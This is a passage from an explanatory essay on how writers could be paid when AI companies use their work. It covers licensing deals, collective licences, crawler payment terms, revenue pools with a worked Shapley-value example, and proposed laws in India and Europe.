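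Journalists fare better in France, where the law entitles them to a fair share of what publishers earn when online services reuse their articles. *Le Monde* agreed to pass a quarter of the revenue from its OpenAI deal to its journalists. If a newspaper with 2,000 journalists received $20 million a year and divided a quarter of it equally among them, each would get $2,500 a year. A HarperCollins author gets a single payment of $2,500 to cover three years.

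Publishers could afford to share licensing income with writers. Kelly calls this income "gravy" because the newspaper has already paid for the reporting, so nearly all of the fee is profit. Unions can therefore reasonably ask for a share, but a publisher whose search traffic is falling will want to use the money to cover its losses.

A publisher can also be paid for a use that doesn't credit it. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that Amazon may use *Times* journalism to train its models, and Everything-PR adds that Amazon can use it in its assistants, Alexa and Rufus. Though Amazon has paid for both uses, an assistant that fetches an article can name the *Times*, while a model trained on the article usually can't.

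### Scholarship: deals made without asking

Several academic publishers signed licences without giving authors a choice. The Bookseller reports concerns about the lack of an opt-out at Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press. Cambridge University Press, by contrast, asked 20,000 authors for permission.

Publishers can license scholars' work to AI companies because scholars commonly transfer or license their rights to get published. The Boston College Law Library notes in a guide for researchers that all the publishers that had announced deals promised to pay authors according to their contracts. Book authors usually get a royalty under these contracts, but journal authors often get nothing because most journals don't pay royalties.

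Wiley earned $49 million from AI licences in its 2026 financial year, according to the Publishers Weekly article that Slashdot quotes. Nobody outside Wiley can work out the payment per title without knowing how many works were involved. As a hypothetical example, if 20,000 authors, as many as Cambridge wrote to, shared 20% of that income, the rate Bloomsbury proposed, they would divide $9.8 million and get $490 each on average. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* advises scholars to ask whether co-authors must share a payment. If 20 contributors to a collection had to share $490, each would get $24.50.

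Scholars lose more than money when AI reuses their work without credit, since citations can help them get jobs and grants. A training licence can't guarantee citations while tools for tracing influence remain unreliable, but a retrieval licence could. A university press that bargains hard for links might therefore do more for its authors than one that wins a higher fee.

*The Third Option* (2026), an article on scholarly publishing, argues that licensing old articles without open rules damages authors' trust, while asking thousands of past authors for permission is expensive and may get few replies. It proposes that publishers ask each author for permission when they accept her article, offer her something in return, and keep the request separate from the editorial decision. This would work for new research but wouldn't help anyone whose publisher has already sold her work, and a young scholar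 whose article has just been accepted may not feel free to refuse.

### One licence for many writers

No AI company will negotiate with Venn over a single blog and a book about ferries. A collective licence solves this by covering many writers' works in one contract. Britain has licensed photocopying this way for decades. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences to schools and businesses, and the money goes to publishers through Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and to authors through ALCS, the society that surveyed 13,574 writers about AI.

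The CLA has extended this system to AI in two steps. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, its business licence has since May 2025 let employees put licensed works into a chatbot's prompt, as long as the tool doesn't train on them. If the scheme covers Venn's book, a museum with this licence could paste a chapter into such a chatbot and ask for a summary.

A separate licence is meant to cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval. PLS and ALCS agreed in April 2025 that the CLA should develop it, and ALPSP (2025), a scholarly publishers' association, describes it as an opportunity for rightsholders who can't negotiate direct deals. PLS began signing up publishers at the London Book Fair in March 2026. The process, as described by Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, runs as follows:

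1. A publisher of any size, including one that doesn't belong to PLS, opts in and supplies the texts it wants to license.
2. The CLA places them in an online store.
3. An AI company pays a fee to use the store for training or retrieval.
4. The CLA's member societies pass the money on.

Authors don't apply to PLS. The CLA sends them to ALCS, and says publishers can keep any direct deals they have.

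When the scheme opened, the CLA had only just begun discussions with AI companies, so there was no income to distribute. PLS did return £48 million from all its licensing in 2024–25, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. That money came from customers who already accepted that they needed a licence, but many AI companies dispute that they need one.

Tom West, who runs PLS, told Tobitt why he expects AI developers to buy licences. He thinks more websites are blocking crawlers, lawsuits are making companies nervous, and developers know they need writing by people. The first two reasons seem stronger than the third, because a company can know it needs human writing and still prefer not to pay for it.

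An author's payment would depend on how many works share the fee. If a company paid £1 million for 10,000 books, and the societies divided it equally among the titles and then split each title's £100 equally between author and publisher, each author would get £50. With ten such customers, an author would get £500 without having to negotiate.

#### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective, an American scheme that licenses web publishers' work to AI companies, got its first customer in November 2026. Until then it was known as RSL. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo will pay a blanket fee, linked to revenue, to use the collective's material in its AI search engine, Scout. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, wouldn't say how much Yahoo will pay. More than 3,000 media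 brands belong to the collective, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*.

Deck (2026), in an extract from Guaglione's article for Nieman Lab, reports that a publisher's share of Yahoo's fee depends on how much of its material the system uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. Material used only to check a fact might earn less.

Credit in this scheme affects how publishers divide the money. Yahoo pays one blanket fee, so leaving out a publisher's name wouldn't obviously change what Yahoo pays, and the rule gives it little financial reason to name more sources. The scheme also pays publishers, who may or may not pass money on to their writers. This isn't a problem for someone like Venn, who publishes her own blog.

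### Terms that a crawler can read

Collective licences of this sort need a way for websites to tell crawlers their terms. Really Simple Licensing, the standard that gave RSL its name, adds a line to a website's robots.txt file. The line points to a machine-readable file that lists the uses the owner allows and what she wants in return. She might ask for a fee per crawler visit, payment whenever an answer uses the page, or only attribution.

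The internet company Cloudflare went further in 2025 with a scheme called Pay Per Crawl. Cloudflare sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can refuse to hand over a page:

1. A crawler asks for Venn's post and identifies itself.
2. Cloudflare checks whether Venn has chosen to admit, block or charge that crawler.
3. If she charges, Cloudflare sends back the price and an error code, 402, which means "payment required".
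4. If the crawler's owner accepts the price, the crawler asks again, Cloudflare delivers the post, and the company pays.

Paying for a page doesn't oblige anyone to name its author. A crawler's operator could pay Venn her cent, and the chatbot could still reproduce the ferryman's story without crediting her, unless her terms required credit and she could enforce them.

#### When a crawler ignores the terms

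A line in robots.txt can't stop a crawler, even if it sets a price. Reddit claims in a lawsuit that Anthropic accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Reddit had asked Anthropic's bots to stay away, Press Gazette reports. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims. Cloudflare can block a crawler it recognises, but one disguised as an ordinary reader may get through. In July 2026 News Corp sued the search company Brave, accusing it of using disguised crawlers.

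In another lawsuit, the *New York Times* and three other newspapers allege that Brave copies their articles and sells them to AI companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity. If that is true, an AI company can get an article without visiting the site that set the price, so better gates on that site wouldn't help. An AI company could also get Venn's post from the travel site that copied it.

Some publishers plan to add terms to their websites that permit crawling only for search, then bill companies that go further and sue those that don't pay (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*). A court would have to decide whether a company agrees to a contract just by sending a crawler to a page that displays one. Even if the court decided that it does, Venn wouldn't sue over $3. The invoices make sense for a publisher with hundreds of thousands of articles, or for a collective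 that can sue on behalf of its members.

Blocking bots may work best as a bargaining tactic. Everything-PR reports that in May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, changed its robots.txt files to refuse all but about 60 approved bots and told AI companies to negotiate. Dow Jones has lawyers who can follow up, but a blogger who did the same would probably disappear from some AI answers.

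#### CC signals

Creative Commons, whose licences already require credit, is developing CC signals for people who want to share their work openly but on fair terms with AI developers. The first version treated attribution as a preference. In May 2026 Creative Commons said it now believed attribution must be a requirement, starting where it is technically possible, such as in systems that fetch pages.

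It is also designing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and other keepers of open collections set conditions for access. Companies that copy in bulk might face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none. In May the tool was still at the research stage, with pilots planned for later in the year. It is for collections, so Venn could benefit if a county archive held her work, but she couldn't use it for her own blog.

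Creative Commons worries that cruder defences do damage. Blocking every bot to keep out an AI company also blocks researchers, archivists and software that helps disabled people read. The Association for Computing Machinery now recommends, as a means of control, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations. This licence restricts human collaborators as well as machines.

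### Do licences leave out most writers?

Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet reach the market. Kelly thinks middle-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them.

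A publisher's size also affects the price, because a threat to sue is worth money only if the publisher can afford to carry it out. News Corp, the *New York Times* and CNN all license their work to some AI companies while suing others. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said in November that the company would try to get AI companies to pay, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and had a commercial deal by May 2026.

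Publishers are co-operating to narrow this gap. The SPUR coalition, whose founders include the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, wants common standards for AI licences, and the *New York Times* joined in October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). But SPUR won't set prices, so smaller publishers would still need someone to bargain for them.

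Collective licences are the best way to get money to writers, and the CLA told UK Parliament that its training licence was intended for medium and small rightsholders. But only writers who join a society such as ALCS get paid, and most writing online comes from people who have never heard of it. Nordic countries have long had a rule that lets a society representing enough writers also license the work of those who haven't joined, unless they object. Applying that rule to AI could get money to far more people. It would also let companies use work without the writer's agreement, but 91% of the writers in the ALCS survey wanted companies to ask first.

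A collecting society can also refuse terms that a lone writer would have to accept. Australia's Copyright Agency, which is considering a similar licence, says any agreement would limit outputs that compete with its members' work.

### Would fees shut out smaller AI developers?

At a flat price per title, only a few companies could afford to license a very large collection of books. The pirated Books3 collection had nearly 200,000 books, and licensing them all at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 each would cost about $1 billion. Apple, one of the richest of these companies, apparently looked for something cheaper.

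Even small charges per visit add up. The Allen Institute for AI trained its largest OLMo model on 3.2 billion documents. At one cent each, they would cost the non-profit $32 million, which OpenAI or Google could easily afford. Publishers might also restrict what it could do with the text. A licence to train on an article is unlikely to include permission to republish it, and OLMoTrace shows people the training texts. If developers had to license all their data, the models whose sources outsiders can check might be the first to disappear.

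Fees that rise with a company's revenue avoid much of this problem. Leeds says the collective ties Yahoo's fee to revenue partly so that newcomers can enter the market. Exemptions for research, like those Creative Commons proposes, would help non-profits. Writers also benefit when small developers survive, because a market with three buyers will pay them less than one with thirty.

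## Could AI companies share revenue with writers?

A fixed licence fee is the same whether a chatbot uses a writer's work once or a million times. Under a revenue share, the AI company sets aside part of its income, such as half its advertising money, and pays writers according to how much it uses their work. Marta Venn wouldn't have to guess what a chatbot's use of the ferryman's story will be worth. But somebody has to decide how to divide the money, and that can affect her payment more than the size of the pool does.

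### Three ways to divide a pool

Suppose an AI company has $10,000 to share among three websites. Venn's blog has 300 pages. Ines Calder, the other historian who published the date of the last Orrin ferry, has 100. The travel site that copied Venn's story has 9,600. The company could pay the same amount for every page, pay each site according to how often answers cite it, or estimate how much each site contributed to the answers. With invented figures for citations and contributions, the payments might be:

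| Website | Equal shares per page | Shares by citation | Shares by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn | $300 | $2,000 (20% of citations) | $6,000 (60% of the contribution) |
| Calder | $100 | $500 (5%) | $1,500 (15%) |
| Travel site | $9,600 | $7,500 (75%) | $2,500 (25%) |

Equal shares are the easiest to run, because the company needs only a list of pages, but they reward sites for publishing a lot. Counting citations is also fairly easy when a system fetches pages, since the company already has the record. The travel site does well under this rule because it ranks above Venn in search results, so answers cite it for her story.

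Paying by contribution suits Venn best if someone can measure the contribution. Such measurement is possible for fetched pages but not yet reliable for training data.

### A worked example of the Shapley value

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine how to pay two people who contributed the same thing. One method, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

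Suppose an answer about the last Orrin ferry earns $100, an unrealistically large sum that keeps the arithmetic simple. Either Venn's page or Calder's can supply the year, so the answer earns $100 with one page or with both. The first page added contributes $100 and the second contributes nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each writer gets $50.

Now add Owen Pell, who has published the old timetable. It gives the hour of the last crossing but not the year. An answer with both the year and the hour earns $120, and the hour alone earns nothing. There are six possible orders:

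| Order of joining | Venn adds | Calder adds | Pell adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn, Calder, Pell | $100 | $0 | $20 |
| Venn, Pell, Calder | $100 | $0 | $20 |
| Calder, Venn, Pell | $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Calder, Pell, Venn | $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Pell, Venn, Calder | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Pell, Calder, Venn | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$53.33** | **$53.33** | **$13.33** |

Pell's timetable is worthless without Venn's or Calder's year, so he gets less than the $20 he brings in, and Venn and Calder each gain $3.33 from his arrival. If people would pay $20 for the timetable by itself, Pell would keep all $20 and the historians would stay at $50 each.

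### Royalties based on contribution

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying royalties this way. Nobody knows how much money an answer would have earned from a model that had never seen Venn's blog, so they use a probability instead. For any group of copyright owners, they ask how likely a model trained on that group's work would be to produce the answer that the user received:

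value of a group = log (probability with the group's work ÷ probability with only public-domain text)

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in an answer's probability counts the same whether it is from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 10%. The researchers calculate each owner's Shapley value from these numbers and replace any negative value with zero. Each owner's share of the royalties is their value divided by the total for all the owners.

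The method is hard to scale because it needs a separate model for every possible combination of owners. Two owners require four models, including one trained on neither owner's work. Ten owners require 1,024 models, 20 require more than a million, and a thousand novelists would require a number 302 digits long.

Wang and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. A company could test a random selection of combinations, or calculate shares for a small sample of answers and apply them to a whole day's income. Another method estimates the values during a single training run. Even so, they expect the scheme to work best when a few owners hold the copyrighted data, and warn that a very small owner's share would be tiny and possibly obscured by random variation.

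They tested the idea on a language model with 410 million weights and five collections of text. When the text to be explained was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts got the highest value, followed by a collection of full medical papers. Wikipedia got a small value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative one. The method therefore identified the right kind of source. But thousands of people wrote those abstracts, and the test didn't cover how to divide the collection's share among them.

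#### Who gets paid when nobody contributed?

In another test, on images, the researchers asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four brands due to share the royalties. The four received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this reassuring because the method didn't favour one brand arbitrarily. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the formula would pay out the whole pool even when the owners' work had contributed almost nothing. A company could avoid this by paying out less when the total contribution is small.

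The AI company will also want a share. Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as one more contributor, without which nobody earns anything. In the example with only Venn and Calder, the company adds nothing if it joins first and $100 if it joins second or third. It would receive $66.67, leaving the historians $16.67 each. If 41 websites had the same fact, the company would keep almost 98%. So a writer whose work is easy to replace would get very little, however much effort she put into it.

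### Schemes already in operation

Commercial schemes avoid most of this difficulty by paying for pages that the system fetches. ProRata (2025), an American start-up, offers to credit and pay publishers whenever its search engine, Gist, uses their material in an answer. According to Tobitt, ProRata keeps half of the advertising revenue from its answers and divides the rest among publishers in proportion to how much of their content went into each answer. Gist uses only licensed material. Digiday reported in June 2025 that 500 publications had joined, including *The Atlantic*, the *Guardian* and *Time*.

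Suppose Gist earns $20 in advertising for every 1,000 answers, 2,000 people ask it about the Orrin ferry, and Venn's post supplies 60% of the material. The answers earn $40, publishers share $20, and Venn gets $12. That is less than the $20 she would earn by charging a cent for each fetch, and it depends on 2,000 people asking Gist about the ferry.

ProRata has since put more emphasis on publishers' own websites. Its *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (2026), a June press release, announces that BuzzFeed, *Sports Illustrated* and three others will add a question bar with advertising to their pages. Together the publishers have up to a billion page views a month, but that figure doesn't show how many people will use the question bar or what it will earn.

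Perplexity first shared advertising revenue with publishers including *Der Spiegel*. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a subscription linked to its web browser. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that participating publishers receive 80% of the subscription fees, and that Perplexity set aside an initial $42.5 million. If subscribers paid $5 a month, the publishers' share would be $48 a year per subscriber, and Perplexity would need about 885,000 subscribers for a year to match that initial sum.

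According to Search Engine Journal, Comet Plus pays a publisher when a person visits its site, when a search answer cites it, and when an AI agent uses it to carry out a task. The third kind of payment matters because an agent planning a trip to the Orrin might read Venn's post without its user ever seeing the page or its advertisements.

Both schemes pay publishers, who must apply or sign an agreement. A self-employed blogger could count as a publisher if the company accepted her. A newspaper's staff reporter depends on her employer to pass the money on, as with fixed-fee licences. The advertised terms give percentages, and Perplexity's $42.5 million is the amount set aside, not the amount paid out. No individual writer seems to have published what she received from either company, so there is no way to tell whether the schemes have made a difference to anyone who writes for a living.

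### How far does a pool go?

A share of a very rich company's revenue sounds generous until one counts the people entitled to it. Assume that an AI company earns $10 billion a year and pays 1% of it, or $100 million, to the owners of the works it trained on, with an equal share for each work:

| Works that qualify | Number | Payment per work |
|---|---|---|
| Books eligible for the Anthropic settlement | 480,000 | $208 |
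| A large library of books | 10 million | $10 |
| Books, articles and some web pages | 1 billion | 10 cents |
| As many documents as OLMo's training data | 3.2 billion | 3 cents |

In the last case, Venn's 300 posts would earn her $9.38 a year. Paying by length wouldn't help a novelist. If the company divided the same pool over 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used to train Llama 3, a 100,000-word novel would earn about 87 cents. At 10% of revenue, it would earn $8.67. None of these figures includes the cost of finding the writers and sending them the money, which could easily exceed 87 cents.

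A revenue pool would pay a worthwhile amount only if most works didn't qualify. Most writers' income from the scheme would depend on the rules about who may register, which kinds of writing count, and how much use a work needs before it earns anything.

#### Filling the pool with machine-made text

Any rule that pays per work also encourages people to produce more works. Suppose a company divides $100 million equally among the 3.2 billion pages in a pool, which is about 3 cents a page, and a page of AI text costs a tenth of a cent to generate. Somebody could add 800 million AI-generated pages for $800,000. The pool would then contain 4 billion pages, each earning 2.5 cents, so the newcomer would collect $20 million and everybody else would lose a fifth of their income from the pool.

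A revenue-sharing scheme could try to exclude AI-generated text, but detectors miss some of it, particularly from fine-tuned models. Paying only for work published before chatbots existed would shut out new writers. Requiring people to register under their real names would do more to slow down fraudsters than to deter publishers that openly use AI.

Paying by citation is harder to exploit, since a page earns nothing until an answer uses it. But a publisher could generate a page for every question someone might ask about a closed ferry, and some of these pages would probably outrank Venn's. AI companies would also have some reason to prefer the generated pages, since text that anyone can generate is cheap to replace.

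A weakness of the Shapley value is that writers can raise their share by posting copies of their work. If Calder posts her page a second time under a false name, three pages appear to supply the year, and each earns $33.33. Calder collects $66.67, while Venn's share falls from $50 to $33.33. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners could copy their data to raise their royalties, or pad their collections with AI-generated images, and assume for now that everyone is honest. A real scheme would have to merge near-identical pages and pay only for the earliest, which again requires knowing who wrote what first.

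### Laws that would require payment

Voluntary schemes reach only the companies that want to take part. Governments could instead require payment from all of them. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence, which lets companies use works without the owners' agreement in return for a fee that the state regulates. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government to set up a payment system for AI training. (Open Future is a European think tank.)

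Under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and writers could not opt out. According to IP Helpdesk (2025), a European Commission service, a developer would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue once it started selling its AI tool. A new central body would collect the money, and copyright societies would distribute it.

Only writers who registered their works would be paid. This keeps the number of shares down, but if Venn hadn't registered, a developer could use her blog and pay into the pool because of it, and her share would go to writers who had. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a legal commentary, asks why the committee has gone so far to help an intermediary in the production of works when it could have helped authors.

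The plan is not yet law. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented within the committee and wanted to let developers train on works unless their owners opted out. The Delhi High Court is considering a news agency's case against OpenAI. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that an interim order in the case found that such training could count as fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. If the court reaches the same conclusion in its final judgment, new legislation may be the only way to make developers pay.

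#### Proposals in Europe

European governments are moving towards compulsory payment but have not agreed on a method. On 17 November 2026, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven countries favoured new rules. By 3 December, thirteen were calling for a change in EU law that would require AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

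Germany's reported plan would charge AI companies when their models' output competes directly with human work, instead of charging for the material the models learn from (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). Writers who allowed training would get royalties through a collecting society, and those who opted out could negotiate their own licences. Mills's article appears on a small news site, so the details need confirmation from a stronger source. Mills adds that nobody has yet defined direct competition or worked out the fee. The definition would matter a lot to Venn, since a chatbot's museum leaflet competes with hers but a chatbot's answer about the ferryman might not.

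Open Future also wants collective payment. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-run licensing market can't cover most of the content developers train on. The French AI company Mistral has itself called for a European levy on content. A developer has good reasons to favour a levy, since a predictable charge would cost it less than lawsuits and might burden bigger rivals more.

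The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (March 2026) called on the European Commission to look for a way to pay for past use of protected works. But it opposed letting developers buy a single global licence for a flat fee, which would rule out the simplest kind of pool.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy that would go into a fund for the open information ecosystem. No individual would have a right to payment, so the money would not have to be divided among writers, and nobody would gain by generating millions of pages. The fund could support a local archive or an encyclopedia, but writers would get nothing directly for their own work.

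#### Would writers or publishers get the money?

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in October that payment schemes defended in the name of creators may leave them with little or nothing. Rijo (2026) explains her reasoning in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. International human rights law protects authors' interests in their own work, but copyright often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio. A law that requires payment to copyright owners therefore does not necessarily fulfil the authors' right.

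Izyumenko examines two remedies, a general levy that supports culture and a right to payment that belongs to each creator, and finds a weakness in each. A levy may fund festivals and libraries without paying the writers whose books were used to train the models. An individual right would pay those writers, especially if publishers could not make them sign it away, but the money would again have to be divided among millions of claimants. One possible compromise would build on France's rule that journalists must receive a fair share of what publishers earn. The publisher would handle the claim, and the law would set the writer's share.

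### Paying only for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, would give up on pools and pay only the people whom AI has harmed. He set out the plan in "Permission to Learn", an essay published on 28 October 2026. As Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, describes it, AI companies could train on anything without asking, and writers could not refuse. After a model's release, a writer whose losses passed a certain threshold could claim her lost profits:

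compensation = profits if the AI had never existed − actual profits

Courts could no longer award fixed damages for copies made in training. Gans acknowledges that the plan would need new legislation.

The reasoning comes from an economic model that Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, works out in full. Suppose that 1,000 people might buy a novelist's e-book, and that the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $10. She earns the most by charging $5, which brings in 500 buyers and $2,500. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a buyer could get the same content from a chatbot instead. Everyone will pay 20% less for the book, so her best price falls to $4. She still has 500 buyers but earns only $2,000. In general:

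profit per potential buyer = ¼ × (1 − chance of getting the content from the AI) × highest price anyone would pay

Her loss is $500, and the AI company would owe her that amount if the threshold were lower. With a $1,000 threshold, she would get nothing until the chance of a leak passed 40%.

In the model, this arrangement can be better for society than either full copyright or none. Writers have as much reason to write good books as before AI, because the company compensates them for large losses. The company can train on everything, and it has a reason to stop its model from repeating books. Gans adds that negotiation may be possible when a system relies on identifiable documents, so his case for not requiring permission is much weaker for pages a system fetches than for training data.

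#### Who would pay for the proof?

The model assumes that once the AI is on sale, everyone learns how much each writer has lost. In practice, writers would have to prove their losses. Brinsa imagines a novelist whose income has fallen and who suspects that an AI service is the cause. She needs an expert to show what she would have earned without AI, but she has lost the royalties that could have paid for one. If she had lost $8,000 and the expert and a lawyer cost $50,000, suing would not be worthwhile, even with a good case.

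Gans partly concedes the point in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, accepting that nobody can measure lost profits perfectly and that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are due. But Brinsa points out that the objection goes beyond fairness, because writers' incentive to keep writing and companies' incentive to prevent leaks both depend on people actually bringing claims.

The threshold makes this worse for writers with low earnings. If it were £10,000 a year, an author on the median UK income of £7,000 could lose all of it to AI and have no claim, while a novelist who lost a tenth of a £200,000 income would qualify. Setting the threshold as a share of past income would be fairer, though it would bring many more small claims.

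The European Parliament's resolution contains ideas that would lower the cost. If a company didn't disclose what it trained on, courts would presume under certain conditions that it had used the writer's work, and a company that lost would pay reasonable legal costs. The presumption would help a writer prove that a company used her book, but not that the use reduced her sales. Joint claims would help more, because a thousand novelists who had each lost $8,000 would have $8 million at stake, enough to pay for one careful study of the market. The study would still have to separate AI's effect from every other cause of falling income, which researchers with detailed sales data have found difficult.

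Fixed damages don't require proof of lost sales, so the authors who sued Anthropic could settle without it. Under Gans's plan, writers would give up claims for fixed damages over training copies.

The plan might also be only half carried out. Gans has filed a brief in the *New York Times* and Authors Guild cases against OpenAI, proposing his approach as a way to judge harm under fair use. If the court decides that training is fair use but Congress never creates the compensation, writers will lose their claim over training and get nothing in exchange.

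Gans accepts that his plan undermines the arguments for moral rights and suggests that an opt-out might preserve them. Without an opt-out, a company could compensate Venn for every lost sale of her ferry book and still tell the ferryman's story without naming her.
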